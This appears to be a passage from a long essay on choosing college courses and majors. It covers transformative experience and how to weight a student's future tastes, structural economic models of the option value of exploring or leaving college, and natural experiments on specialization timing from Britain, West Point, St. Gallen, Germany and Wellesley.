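The example assumes that she knows how each subject would change her. If philosophy had a one in four chance of leaving her tastes unchanged, her average later score for it would be 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80. Philosophy would then be worth 50 + 30w, less than law at every weight below 1. A student who hopes to acquire a taste should therefore ask how often others who tried have succeeded.

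The scores themselves are also a problem, because she cannot compare hers with her room-mate's and may be no better able to compare today's with those she would give in four years. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this. One approach it considers is to line up the scales using fixed points, which are outcomes that all her selves value equally. Suppose studying philosophy would not change how she feels about a summer in a warehouse or a month travelling with friends, which she scores at 20 and 60 today. If she would score them at 30 and 80 as a philosophy graduate, her later score of 90 for philosophy converts to 20 + (90 − 30) × 40/50, or 68 on today's scale. Law then wins whatever the weights. The method depends on finding two outcomes that she would value the same after the course, which is harder for a degree than for a single course.

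### Are the weights arbitrary?

Nothing in the student's situation determines whether her future self should get 0.6 or 0.7 of the weight. Yet law ranks higher at 0.6 and philosophy at 0.7, so it seems she could get whichever answer she wanted by choosing the weight.

She does not need an exact weight, however, just as she did not need an exact probability that biology would suit her. She only has to judge whether her later tastes should count for more than twice as much as her present ones. She cannot avoid choosing a weight by considering only her present tastes, because that gives her later tastes a weight of zero, which needs defending as much as any other weight.

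Other considerations also affect the weight. She will hold some values for much longer than others, which favors the graduate, who may live with the result for sixty years. But Pettigrew discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that a person may reasonably care less about future selves who have less in common with her. Philosophy would move this student's score by 40 points and law by only 10, so she might give the philosophy graduate a weight of 0.5 and the law graduate 0.7. Philosophy would then be worth 70 and law 77. These considerations narrow the range but do not fix a number, so two sensible students with the same scores could still choose differently. That may be the right result for a choice about what kind of person to become, but it means the method cannot settle a close case.

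### Courses that make her easy to please

Suppose there is an undemanding third subject that encourages smugness, which the student rates at 40 today but would rate at 100 after studying it. Its value is 40 + 60w, which exceeds that of philosophy once w passes 0.5 and that of law once w passes 0.6. The method therefore seems to rate a course more highly for lowering her standards.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the same problem in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hold that a government may steer people towards an option if they themselves would judge it to be better. But sometimes people approve afterwards only because the steering has changed their values, and then their approval is poor evidence that the steering was a good idea.

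Giving the student's present values some weight is part of the reply, since it limits how much her later delight can count in favor of a bad course. Putting her present and later values on a common scale also helps if the course makes her more pleased with everything, but not if it makes her more pleased only with that subject.

In that case she can ask whether she now wants to become the person the course would make her. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more for frivolity, which he could learn to do by spending time with a witty friend. Jane wants to become someone who loves music. Our student presumably does not want to become smug. If she gives weight only to future selves she would be glad to become, the subject that would make her smug falls back to 40. This test can rule out changes that would turn out well. It would have kept Ullmann-Margalit's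 reluctant father childless, and he was happy as a parent. It is still a sensible safeguard for a student, who will usually have other good courses to choose from.

The method can also undervalue a course, when the course raises the student's standards. Pettigrew's Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then regret having written it. Similarly, a student who loves her own poems may think less of them after a term of reading better ones. If she scored the course only by how pleased she would be with her work, she would avoid it. She should also score what she would gain as a reader.

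### Which courses are like this

Callard thinks liberal education as a whole is aspirational, but she is analyzing an ideal and does not address how often colleges live up to it. Like Paul and Ullmann-Margalit, she relies on examples, which show that courses can form tastes but not how often they do.

Most choices between single courses seem to involve ordinary uncertainty about the course rather than a change in what the student values. A student deciding whether to take a second course in economics already knows what economics is like. Someone who takes introductory statistics because her major requires it wants a skill, and someone who takes a laboratory course may mainly want to know whether she can tolerate three hours at a bench. The methods for trial courses and reservation prices suit all of these cases. They probably suit our student's biology course too, with some allowance for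 a taste that grows as she learns more.

Courses in music, poetry, philosophy or an ancient literature are more likely to form tastes, because beginners cannot yet see much of what people enjoy in them. Callard worked through thousands of pages of translation before she began to see the value of classics. A whole degree in law or medicine may also change a student's values, through years of training among lawyers or doctors, as police work would change Aneri's. Paul lists going to college and becoming a lawyer among experiences that can be transformative. A single introductory law course is not on that scale, and a student who dislikes it can usually move on.

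The difference matters most when a course starts badly. Suppose a student thinks there is an even chance that biology suits her. If she takes a trial that is right 80 per cent of the time and has a poor experience, her estimate should fall to 0.2. Suppose she also thinks a poetry course has an even chance of making her love poetry, and that the first month bores 80 per cent of the students who will come to love it and 90 per cent of those who never will. If she is bored, her estimate should fall only to 40/85, or 0.47. She would do well to decide before the course begins how many weeks of boredom she will put up with.

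## Estimates from models fitted to student records

The earlier examples used invented figures, such as a 0.4 chance that biology suits the student and a loss of 10 points for leaving it. Economists have tried to estimate the real values from the transcripts and earnings of thousands of students. The main studies assume that a student has fixed abilities, or one field that suits her best, which she gradually discovers in college. They leave out courses that create new tastes.

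Student records show what people did under the rules they faced, but not directly how the same people would have fared if they had had to make a permanent choice on the first day. Economists estimate this in three steps, using a structural model, which is a set of equations for how students learn and choose.

1. They write down what a student wants, what she knows at each point and how she revises her beliefs. They leave some quantities blank, such as how much a grade reveals about ability or how much more a good match pays.
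2. A computer searches for the values that make simulated students enrol, drop out, change field and earn as much like the real ones as possible.
3. They keep those values, change the rules (for example, by making the simulated students commit before they start) and compare the results.

The last step compares a group of students with itself, which no comparison between countries can do. But the result depends on the assumptions made in the first step, and some of those bias it in a known direction.

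### The freedom to leave college

Stange (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, applied this method to 2,055 American men in the National Educational Longitudinal Study (NELS) who left high school in 1992. At the end of each college year, his simulated students see their grades, have some good or bad luck, such as a job offer or an illness, and decide whether to continue. Stange then simulated the same men having to fix their years of college in advance. His option value is the difference in average welfare between the two simulations, in dollars.

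As in the biology example, being able to leave college is valuable only if a student might learn something that changes his mind, so Stange had to estimate the size of these surprises from students' behavior. In American data, men who complete four years of college earn much more over their lifetimes than those who never attend, but men who complete one, two or three years earn only slightly more. Yet 28 per cent of male high school graduates start college and leave before completing four years. Few would do so if they had foreseen everything and cared mainly about pay. In Stange's model, they leave because college brings large surprises, with a standard deviation equivalent to about $82,000 of lifetime earnings.

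Some of what students learn is about their own ability. After one year, in the best forecast of a student's next grades, his background and school record have 53 per cent of the weight and his college grades have 47 per cent. After three years, college grades have 79 per cent.

Stange estimates that the average high school graduate would pay $14,900 in 1992 dollars, more than twice that in today's money, to keep the right to make decisions about college year by year. That is 14 per cent of the total value of being able to go to college, and 32 per cent for men who were nearly indifferent between going and not going. The value varies a good deal with the college grades a man could expect.

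| Expected grade average | Option value (1992 dollars) | Share of the value of being able to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300 | 7% |
| 1.5 | 3,200 | 25% |
| 2.0 | 16,800 | 35% |
| 2.5 | 25,000 | 19% |
| 3.0 | 16,600 | 6% |
| 3.5 | 12,200 | 3% |

Men in the middle gain most because new information is most likely to change their minds, just as a trial course is worth most to a student who is evenly torn. About 60 per cent of the average value comes from what students learn in the first year, and about 20 per cent from each of the next two years.

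The figures do not include the value of being able to switch majors. Stange's simulated students can switch under both rules, so that value cancels out when he subtracts one result from the other. He leaves estimating it to later research.

### What broad study reveals

In *The Major Decision*, a preliminary 2015 draft, the economists Luc Bridet and Margaret Leighton studied the choice of subject itself. They used a survey that followed about 10,000 Americans for ten years after they earned bachelor's degrees in 1992–93. They kept only people who had graduated aged 21 to 23 in high-earning quantitative majors, which they grouped into science and mathematics, engineering, and business and economics.

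Transcripts do not record when a student decides on a major. Bridet and Leighton therefore dated the decision to the year when the share of her credits in her eventual major passed a threshold. They set the threshold for each major so that half its graduates had passed it by the end of the second year.

In these records, students are about 1.5 percentage points less likely to work in a related field ten years after graduation for each year they delay specializing. Bridet and Leighton attribute this to differences between the students who specialize early and those who explore longer. Students who soon become sure of their field specialize early, while those still exploring in the third year have had mixed evidence about which field suits them. On this explanation, the pattern does not show that exploring does students no good.

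The simulated student takes a mixture of subjects until she is confident enough about one field, and then specializes in it. The confidence she requires falls over time. In an illustration with two fields, she specializes at the outset only if she thinks one of them has a chance above 0.71 of being the right field, but late in her studies 0.55 is enough. By then she could earn more if she left for work, so each extra term costs her more. She also has less specialized study ahead of her, so knowing the right field is worth less. Late specializers therefore choose on weaker evidence and are more often wrong, which produces the pattern in the records.

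The version of the model that Bridet and Leighton fitted to the data has three fields. Each third of a year of mixed study gives the student a signal that points to one of them. They estimate that this signal points to the right field 39 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. What she learned before college points to the right field 49 per cent of the time.

Suppose her school years point to science, so that she gives science a chance of 0.49 and engineering and business 0.255 each. If her first college signal points to engineering, Bayes's rule lowers science to 0.46 and raises engineering to 0.30, so she should still prefer science. She should prefer engineering only after three signals in a row for it, which would take a full year. On these estimates, a single term of mixed courses would hardly ever change a student's choice.

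Bridet and Leighton also write that a year of mixed study is as informative as everything a student learned before college. Their estimates don't seem to support that. With no other information, a student with three such signals would pick the right field about 41 per cent of the time, well below 49 per cent.

Grades are one source of such signals. *College Attrition and the Dynamics of Information Revelation* (Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much students learn from them, using the records of 2,300 American men born between 1980 and 1984. The men in its model are unsure of their abilities in five areas: two-year colleges, science majors, other four-year majors, white-collar work and blue-collar work. They learn about these abilities from their grades and wages, and news about one also changes their beliefs about the others.

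Arcidiacono and colleagues find that ability accounts for 33 to 37 per cent of the variation in first-year grades that a male student could not have predicted, and noise accounts for the rest. If his average is a point higher than he expected from his record, he should raise his estimate of his ability by only about a third of a point.

They also find a correlation of 0.83 between ability in science majors and ability in other four-year majors. Good grades in one therefore suggest ability in the other, but are little help in judging which suits a student better. The earlier calculations used Malamud's example, which treated match quality in two subjects as independent. A student who knew her match quality in both exactly could then expect to gain 2.82 units by picking the better one. With a correlation of 0.83, she could expect to gain only about 1.16.

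That may be too gloomy for an actual choice of courses. "Science" and "other" are very broad groups, and grades leave out enjoyment.

A man learns even less from his grades about his ability at work, because the correlations between the academic abilities and the two work abilities are all below 0.3. He learns more about his white-collar ability from his wages in white-collar work, since ability accounts for 49 per cent of the unpredicted variation in them once he has left college, but by then it is late to choose a different major.

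### What an early choice would cost

Bridet and Leighton used their fitted model to simulate a rule that makes every student specialize after a third of a year.

| | Major in the field that suits them best | Move to it at work | Never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students choose when to specialize | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| Students must specialize at the start | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Among people with the same education, working in the right field pays an estimated 20 per cent more than working in another. Changing fields after graduation costs about 1.5 years of wages, so people who find themselves in the wrong field often stay there.

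The forced choice raises the share of people who never reach their best field by 7 percentage points, but only 3 of those points come from worse choices of major. The other 4 arise because fewer people switch fields afterwards, since early specializers would lose more skill by leaving. The forced choice also raises the share of graduates who work in the field they studied from 76 to 80 per cent, so judging universities by that share would make early specialization look like an improvement.

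The draft's introduction puts the average loss at 1.5 per cent of lifetime earnings, but its discussion of the simulation puts it at about 3 per cent of wages, or the return on 0.45 of a year of specialized study. If seven graduates in every hundred lose a premium of 20 per cent, the average loss is 1.4 per cent, which is close to the lower figure. On either estimate, a few people lose a lot and most lose little or nothing.

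Bordon and Fu (2015), in *College-Major Choice to College-Then-Major Choice*, ran the opposite simulation for Chile, where applicants choose a university and a major together and can rarely transfer. They fitted their model to the test scores and enrolments of 10,000 students from the 2011 intake and to the earnings of earlier graduates. In the model, students learn how well they cope with each type of course only by taking it. Under Chile's actual rules, a student who finds that her major does not suit her can only stay in it or drop out.

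Bordon and Fu then let the simulated universities admit students without a major, who could then try several subjects before choosing one. The share of students who stayed in college rose from 75 to 86 per cent. Average student welfare, which counts enjoyment as well as pay, rose by 1 per cent. Women, students from poorer families and students with lower scores were more likely to gain, and the most advantaged students lost.

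Part of this result comes from the change in classmates rather than from students learning about themselves. Admission without majors mixes students in their first classes, and Bordon and Fu estimate that classmates affect later pay. A student's own ability matters more than that of her classmates in the elite majors and less in the others. Students in the less selective majors may therefore gain more from stronger classmates than those in the elite majors lose from weaker ones. The 1 per cent figure combines this effect with the benefit of choosing later, so it is not a pure option value.

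Arcidiacono and colleagues simulated giving every man full knowledge of his abilities when he left high school, rather than forcing an early choice. The share who earned a four-year degree rose by 4.4 points, even though the share who never went to college rose by more than 5. Some men who would have enrolled and dropped out no longer enrolled, and some who had wrongly thought themselves unsuited to college went and finished. Graduation rose by more than 6 points among men from poorer families and by less than half as much among men from richer ones. As with the perfect information in the trial-course example, no real course could provide this much knowledge.

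### Information against skill

Two of the studies allow a rough comparison between the better match and the skill that a student gives up by exploring. Bridet and Leighton estimate that courses outside a graduate's field of work pay 90 per cent as much as courses in it. A year spread evenly over three fields therefore gives her

1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.93

of a year of skill in whichever field she enters. Two such years lose her about 0.13 of a year of specialized study. By Bridet and Leighton's reckoning, forced early choice costs the equivalent of 0.45 of a year even after counting the skill it adds, so the better match is worth several times the lost skill.

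That conclusion depends heavily on the 90 per cent figure, which comes from three fields that have a lot in common. Calculus is useful to both engineers and economists, but a history course may do less for a nurse. Several alternative versions of Bridet and Leighton's estimates put the figure at 66 per cent. Students would then lose 0.45 of a year of skill over two years of mixed study, more than three times as much as at 90 per cent. That would not by itself reverse their result, because other estimates change along with this one, but it would weaken it considerably.

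In Bordon and Fu's simulations, whether postponing the choice helps depends on how much skill students lose by it. If they lose none, average welfare rises by 3 per cent. If the first period of college adds nothing to their skill and they all have to study longer to make up for it, welfare falls by 1 per cent. The 1 per cent gain comes from a middle case, in which a student needs less extra time if she took more of her early courses in the major she later chose. If welfare falls in proportion to the skill lost, the gain disappears once students lose about three-quarters of what they would have learned in the first period. Students should lose much less than that in a general first year that counts towards most majors, but a student who spends a year on subjects unrelated to her final major may come close.

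### What the models take for granted

The finding that free choice beats forced choice is an assumption in two of these studies. Stange proves that option value in his model can never be negative, for any student. Bridet and Leighton acknowledge that a rule about when to specialize makes their students worse off "by construction". The reason is the one behind Good's theorem, and the same exceptions apply: if an early deadline helped students who misread their courses or give in to temptation, neither model could detect it. The data can therefore inform only the size of the benefit. (Bordon and Fu's result could have gone either way, because they impose the delay on everyone and make it cost skill.)

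The estimated value of being able to leave college depends on what the economist counts as a surprise. Stange assumes that students can borrow freely, so if a man leaves because he has run out of money and cannot get a loan, the model attributes this to a large, unexpected change of heart. This makes the right to leave look more valuable. Stange also treats leaving college as final, although between 16 and 29 per cent of leavers in his data, depending on when they left, were back the following year. He thinks this probably makes his estimate too high. Arcidiacono and colleagues, whose model allows men to return, report that about 40 per cent of those who left college in their data came back at some point.

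Stange tested his result by relaxing three other assumptions, about transfers between colleges, the speed of learning and how heavily students discount the future when they enrol. With all three relaxed, the average option value rose from $14,900 to $44,600. But option value stayed between 12 and 19 per cent of the total value of college in every version, so the percentage is the safer figure to quote.

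Bridet and Leighton's estimates are less stable, because quite different sets of values fit their data about equally well. When they fixed the premium for a good match at 15.5 per cent instead of 20, the fit was almost as close, but the estimated cost of changing fields rose from about 1.6 years of wages to 4.7, and the value of outside courses fell from 90 to 82 per cent. Their model also fits engineers poorly, since they leave engineering more often than it predicts and earn well when they do. Many go into business and management, which the model treats like any other job outside their field.

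Two checks give some support to Stange's model. He left family income out of his equations, but his simulated men from richer families still enrolled and graduated more often than those from poorer ones, as the real men did. The model also closely matches how graduation rates rise with first-year grades. It could still be wrong about the effects of making students commit on the first day, because nobody in the records had to.

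Estimates can change a lot between versions of the same study. In a 2016 version by Arcidiacono and colleagues, removing uncertainty about ability raised the graduation rate by 9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 in the 2025 version.

The samples are also narrow. Stange studied only men, as did Arcidiacono and colleagues, who wanted to avoid modeling decisions about having children. Bridet and Leighton left out everyone who dropped out or majored in the humanities. Bordon and Fu had no college grades, so they had to assume that a student learns everything about her fit with a major at once. None of the four studies estimates the value of a single trial course.

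## What happened where students had to commit earlier or later

The American students in those records could mostly decide when to specialize, so economists had to simulate the effect of an early deadline. But some universities have made students commit early, and others have fixed which subjects students study before they choose. Economists call these situations natural experiments, because a rule the students did not pick sorts them into groups whose outcomes researchers can compare.

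### England and Scotland

At the start of her last year of school, an English student in the 1970s applied to study one subject at a particular university. If she changed her mind after arriving, most universities made her start again. A Scottish student usually entered a broad faculty, took three or more subjects in her first year, and chose one at the end of her second. Many Scots left school a year earlier than the English, and most took four years over a degree instead of three, so the two groups graduated at about the same age, but the Scots had chosen their subject roughly two academic years later. The difference goes back to nineteenth-century laws on Scottish universities, not to what students in the 1970s wanted.

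Malamud (2009), in *Discovering One's Talent*, tested his model of specialization by comparing how many English and Scottish graduates took jobs unrelated to their subject. English students specialized earlier, and in the model early specializers lose more skill by switching. If degrees mainly taught skills, the English should therefore have switched less than the Scots. They should have switched more only if students learned a good deal from their courses about what suited them, and a good match mattered enough at work to outweigh the lost skill.

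Malamud sorted subjects and jobs into twelve broad groups and counted a graduate as a switcher if her job was in a different group from her subject. He had university records for 13,882 people who graduated in 1980 and were in work within a year. About 49 per cent of those with degrees from England had switched, compared with 42 per cent of those with degrees from Scotland. Among graduates with the same subject and similar backgrounds and school results, the Scottish group was about 6 percentage points less likely to switch. The table gives this estimate and his main checks, with 95 per cent margins of error.

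| Comparison, holding subject constant | Difference in switching (points) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish against English degrees | −6.4 | ±3.3 |
| The same, also holding region of work constant | −4.8 | ±4.5 |
| The same as the top row, using where students lived before university | −8.9 | ±3.7 |
| Welsh against English degrees | −0.1 | ±3.7 |
| Scottish against English graduate degrees | +2.1 | ±8.2 |

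Comparing students by home region accounts for those who crossed the border. English students made up about a sixth of those at Scottish universities, and some may have gone there because they could not decide on a subject. Undecided students would probably switch more than most, which would make Scottish universities look worse at matching people to work than they were. As expected, the gap grows when Malamud allows for this.

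Welsh universities, like English ones, admitted students to a single subject, and their graduates switched at the same rate as English graduates. That is good evidence against the idea that any small country next to England would show a gap. The check with graduate degrees is weaker. England and Scotland both admit graduate students to one specific field, so there should be no difference, and Malamud found no statistically significant one. But the margin of error is so wide that he could have missed a gap of 6 points.

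A more serious worry is that Scottish employers may have preferred people with a matching degree, since about 61 per cent of the Scottish graduates worked in Scotland. When Malamud compares graduates working in the same region, the gap shrinks but remains in the university records. In a smaller survey, with only 213 Scots, a gap of 8.6 points disappears. Malamud warns against reading too much into this, because people who decide to switch may also decide to move. With only two countries to compare, we can't be sure whether employers' preferences explain the gap.

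The gap also varies by subject. Among people who graduated between 1980 and 1992, it was about 20 points in the arts, 14 in mathematics and computing, and 10 in the social sciences. Malamud found no clear gap in health, business or education. Hardly anyone with a medical degree leaves medicine in either country, so choosing later could prevent few mistakes in that field.

His measure of switching is crude. It counts a physics graduate who becomes a programmer as a switcher, even if she uses much of what she learned or had planned the move all along.

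### What the early choice cost

In the companion study that sets out the wage model, Malamud looked at pay in the smaller survey. Graduates who took a job unrelated to their subject earned 6 to 7 per cent less in their first year than those who took a related one. Six years after graduation the gap had gone, because the switchers' pay had grown faster. That fits a simple story in which people who change fields start behind and catch up by learning on the job. (Some of the first-year gap may reflect who switches, since an indecisive graduate might have earned less anyway.)

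Average pay did not differ detectably between the two countries in either the first year or the sixth. Neither did graduates' ratings of how far their degree had helped them get an interesting job or made them widely educated. But the survey is too small to show that the timing of the choice makes no difference in the long run. It had usable wages for only 206 Scots, and the margin of error on the pay gap after six years is about 10 per cent either way. The simulated loss from choosing early in the United States was between 1.5 and 3 per cent of pay, a difference too small for this survey to detect.

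Malamud suggests three explanations for why pay was similar despite the extra switching in England. The advantage of choosing late may lie mostly in enjoyment, which wages don't measure. Alternatively, the English may have caught up because they could switch, as his model predicts when match quality pays well. A third possibility is that a good match pays well enough to make early choosers switch more, but not well enough to raise late choosers' average pay above theirs. There is a little evidence that enjoyment matters, since switchers in the survey gave their degree less credit for getting them an interesting job, even when Malamud compared people on the same pay.

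Graduates who had switched once were also more likely to change occupational field again by the sixth year. Among those who had not switched, Scots were about 14 percentage points less likely than the English to change field later. This again is what we would expect if the Scots had made fewer mistakes, but it could also be because Scottish employers offered steadier jobs in each field.

### Why students who choose late of their own accord switch more

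Within each country, the pattern is reversed. British universities where more students changed subject during the degree also had more graduates in unrelated jobs. The individual students who changed subject were also more likely to switch fields when they started work. Bridet and Leighton found the same among American graduates and attributed it to late choosers being less sure of their field.

Both patterns can be true at once under that explanation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 of every 100 students know what they want and have a 30 per cent chance of ending up in an unrelated job whether they choose early or late. The other 30 do not know what they want, and their chance is 70 per cent if they must choose early and 50 per cent if they can wait.

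If everyone is free, the decided students choose early and the undecided ones wait. Then 30 per cent of the early choosers switch and 50 per cent of the late ones do, so waiting looks harmful. Yet waiting has cut the undecided students' chance of switching by 20 points. Now suppose one country makes everyone choose early and another makes everyone choose late. The rates are

early: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 per cent

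late: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 = 36 per cent

and the benefit of waiting becomes visible, because each country now has the same mixture of decided and undecided students.

Scots do not seem to be generally less inclined to change their minds, since 18 per cent of them changed subject between entering university and graduating, compared with 7 per cent of students in England. They seem to have made their changes earlier, when they had less to lose by changing.

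So a student who is still unsure in her second year should not take the poor record of late deciders as a reason to hurry. She resembles them because she is unsure, and choosing tomorrow would not make her any surer. Her decision should depend on whether she will learn anything by waiting and what she would lose by delaying.

### Taking a course just before the choice

The English and Scottish comparison concerns two years of study, but a much smaller difference in timing affected what students chose at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Students there take the same required courses for two years, and the registrar decides when they take each one. *Timing Matters* (Patterson, Pope and Feudo, 2023) studies years in which students had to declare a major during a window of four to five weeks early in their third semester. The registrar gave about half of them economics and philosophy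 that semester and American politics and geography the next. The other half took the two pairs in the opposite order. Nothing about the students affected which half they joined, and the two halves looked alike on almost every characteristic that Patterson and colleagues could check.

Among 8,777 students, about 5.5 per cent chose the major matching a course they were taking at the time, compared with about 2.6 per cent for a course they were due to take the following semester. At graduation the figures were 4.9 and 3.5 per cent, so roughly half the difference lasted.

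| Major | Took economics and philosophy first | Took politics and geography first |
|---|---|---|
| Economics or philosophy, at first choice | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| Economics or philosophy, at graduation | 9.4% | 7.5% |
| Politics or geography, at first choice | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Politics or geography, at graduation | 6.0% | 9.7% |

The effect varied by subject. Taking economics or geography in the semester of choice raised the share of students choosing that subject by about 5 percentage points. The rise was 1.6 points for politics and 0.6 points for philosophy, and the philosophy effect had disappeared by graduation.

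Students who had encountered economics had information that the others lacked, and people who are unsure about a subject tend to avoid it. A rise at the first choice therefore does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Our student, for example, would never choose biology for good without a trial, but would choose it 44 times in 100 after a trial that is right 80 per cent of the time.

The later results are harder to explain by information. By the end of the second year, both halves had taken all four courses. Classes for the major had not yet begun, and students needed only two signatures to change major. If students had weighed the same evidence in the same way, the order of the courses should no longer have mattered. Patterson and colleagues think that many simply stayed with the major they had already picked, which behavioral economists call status quo bias.

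Patterson and colleagues also doubt that information explains the first choice. Even students who gave a course some of their lowest ratings and earned some of their lowest grades in it were 0.9 points more likely to choose the matching major if they took the course in the semester when they chose a major. The effect did not shrink among students who had already taken a college-level course in the subject, or who had named it as an interest before they arrived, though the estimates for earlier courses are imprecise. Patterson and colleagues favor availability bias, the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind, as the explanation.

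The evidence from bad experiences is weaker than it looks because the window for declaring closed by 11 October at the latest, well before students had final grades or filled in evaluations. Some students who ended up hating a course may still have been enjoying it when they declared. Patterson and colleagues say they cannot rule out that students were responding to new information.

West Point is also unusual. Its graduates owe the Army five years of service, only 14 per cent of the students were women, and nobody could take a course early to find out more. The rigid timetable makes the comparison easier to interpret, but it also leaves students with few other ways to learn about a subject, which may well make the effect larger.

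### Mistaking tiredness for dislike

West Point's registrar also decides the hour of each class. *Attribution Bias in Major Decisions* (Haggag, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 18,753 students to test whether tired students blame the subject for their tiredness. It compared students who had exactly the same courses but different timetables, and accounted for athletes, whose practice often kept them out of early classes.

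Students with a 7:30 a.m. section of a required course were about 10 per cent less likely to graduate in the matching major, a drop of 0.2 percentage points from a base of 1.9 per cent. Each class a student had taken immediately beforehand, without a break, lowered the chance by a similar amount. Haggag and colleagues compared students in the same room with the same instructor for this second result, so a dull or tired instructor cannot explain it.

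Haggag and colleagues call this attribution bias, in which a person mistakes the effect of a passing state, such as tiredness or thirst, for a lasting quality of the thing she was trying. Students may also avoid a subject without any bias, because they learned less while tired and are now behind. Haggag and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this explanation. In subjects with two required courses, such as chemistry and mathematics, tiredness lowered grades in the first course but not the second. Also, a 7:30 class lowered grades more than three times as much as having another class beforehand did, but both discouraged students from choosing a major about equally.

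As a further check, they looked at fourth-semester courses, which students took after declaring a major. The hour of those classes did not predict the major, as expected if the timetables were as good as random.

For comparison, Haggag and colleagues estimated that an instructor whose earlier ratings in the same course were one standard deviation higher raised a student's chance of choosing the matching major by 0.19 percentage points, about as much as avoiding the early class did.

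### How far to trust one trial course

These effects are small for any one course, and most West Point students would have graduated in the same major whatever their timetable. But the earlier calculations about trial courses assumed that the student interprets her experience correctly, and the West Point results show two ways she might not.

Suppose an early class puts off a tenth of both the suited and the unsuited students who would otherwise have chosen biology after the trial. Of every 100 students, 28.8 suited ones then switch to biology instead of 32, and 10.8 unsuited ones instead of 12. This reduces the trial's value from 6 points to 0.3 × (28.8 − 10.8) = 5.4.

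Being drawn to a subject by a recent course may do more harm. It works like the earlier case of a student who talks herself into biology after a poor experience. A one in ten chance of that cuts the trial's value to 4.8 points, less than the 5 points she was expected to give up for it. A rule written down in advance would help here too.

A student can also allow for the conditions in which she took a course. A bad experience in a 7:30 biology class with a poor lecturer should lower her estimate of biology less than a bad experience at eleven with a good one. If she is seriously considering two subjects, it is better to take both in the same term than to take one the year before and the other just as she decides. If she can't, she can put off the decision until a few months after the later course, provided waiting does little harm. After she declares, she might ask once whether she would choose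 the same major if she were starting again, since the West Point students seem to have asked this too rarely.

None of this is a reason to skip trial courses. A student who distrusts a trial because of its hour or timing has reason to look for other evidence without the same flaw, such as a conversation with older students.

### Being made to write about a subject

At the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, students choose a major at the end of their first year. Before that, they must write a substantial paper in business, economics or law. They may rank the three fields, but each discussion section has the same number of papers in each, and more students want business than there are places. A computer program assigns the fields in an order that students know nothing about, and those who want business but come late in the order get another field.

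Fricke, Grogger and Steinmayr, in *Exposure to Academic Fields and College Major Choice*, studied the 3,229 students who had ranked business first, economics second and law third. The 533 who had to write about economics were 2.7 percentage points more likely to major in it than those who wrote about business. About 6 per cent of the whole group majored in economics. Writing about law raised the share majoring in law by 1.6 percentage points, but that estimate is barely distinguishable from chance.

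Simply comparing all the students, regardless of which subject they asked to write about, gives a very different answer. Those who wrote about economics were 13.5 points more likely to major in it, five times as many. Most of that difference arose because students who already liked economics asked to write about it. Figures for how many students "discover" a subject through an elective they picked themselves can be inflated in the same way.

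St. Gallen students also attend lectures in all three fields, so their paper added to what they already knew of the field. The effect came from students who drew topics that outsiders would not usually think of as economics. A student who cares about the environment might learn, for example, that economists study pollution rules. This looks more like an effect of information than the West Point results do. It also suggests that the standard introductory course may mislead students about the subject, even if it gives an accurate picture of its own contents.

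Fricke and colleagues hoped to learn whether these students had found a better match, by checking what they graduated in. Among the earlier cohorts, the effect on graduating in economics was 1.6 points, but the margin was too wide to tell whether it had faded to nothing or held steady. Their evidence therefore establishes that a paper can change a choice, without showing that it improved it. (The paper also raised grades in economics by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so some of its effect may have come through skill.)

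### Early offers in Germany

German universities admit applicants to a particular programme, so students must choose a subject before studying it at university. A national clearinghouse handles many of the places. Offers arrive over several weeks, and applicants can hold one while they wait for others. The economists Julien Grenet, YingHua He and Dorothea Kübler found that applicants accepted early offers more often than later ones, although the programmes making the early offers were no more desirable.

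If applicants already knew their preferences, the timing of an offer they could keep should not affect their choice. Grenet, He and Kübler conclude that students work out what they want during the admissions process. Finding out about a programme takes effort, so they look most closely at those that have already offered them a place.

Focusing on programmes that make early offers can be reasonable. An applicant gains nothing from researching a programme that will reject her, and an early offer shows her which programme is worth researching. But the offer dates then determine which programmes she looks at carefully. Grenet, He and Kübler propose sending the early offers together in one batch, so that students know their options before they investigate them. An applicant can get some of the same benefit by spending as much time reading about a later offer as she spent on the first.

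### When students switch, and how the undecided fare

Patterson and colleagues quote a 2016 analysis by Venit of 401,314 full-time students who started at 41 four-year American institutions between 2000 and 2008. About 65 per cent made their last declaration of a major within their first four semesters, 24 per cent in the fifth, and 11 per cent later. At West Point, where everyone declares in the third semester, Haggag and colleagues report that 83 per cent graduate in the major they first chose.

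These figures measure what students do under particular rules. Students may switch rarely because they chose well or because their college makes switching hard, as English universities did. The rate of switching alone cannot show whether a student considering a change should make it.

The same problem is worse in records on undecided students. At St. Gallen, 58 per cent of the students who gave no subject ranking for their paper did not pass the first year at the first attempt, compared with 32 per cent of those who ranked business, economics and law in that order. Fricke and colleagues think many of the students who left the form blank were not committed to their studies in the first place, and some may just have missed the deadline. The gap is therefore weak evidence that indecision itself is harmful, and pressing these students to name a subject would not have made them work harder.

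A fair test would compare equally committed students who differed only in when they had to decide. Comparing England with Scotland comes closer to this than any comparison between students who declared early and students who declared late.

### Making it cheaper to try a subject

Colleges could also make exploring less risky while keeping the same deadline for choosing. A student who fears for her grades may avoid an unfamiliar subject even when trying it would help her. Several American colleges therefore hide first-semester grades or record them only as pass or fail.

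The economists Kristin Butcher, Patrick McEwan and Akila Weerapana evaluated one such policy, which Wellesley College in Massachusetts introduced in 2014. First-semester students moved towards science and mathematics courses, where grades are typically lower, but they did not take more of these subjects in later semesters. Their first-semester work also got worse, by about 0.13 of a grade point on the letter grades that instructors still recorded. The economists attributed the decline mainly to students making less effort.

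Trying chemistry may have served its purpose for some students who took no later science courses, by showing them that it did not suit them. A count of later enrolments cannot distinguish these students from those who learned nothing.

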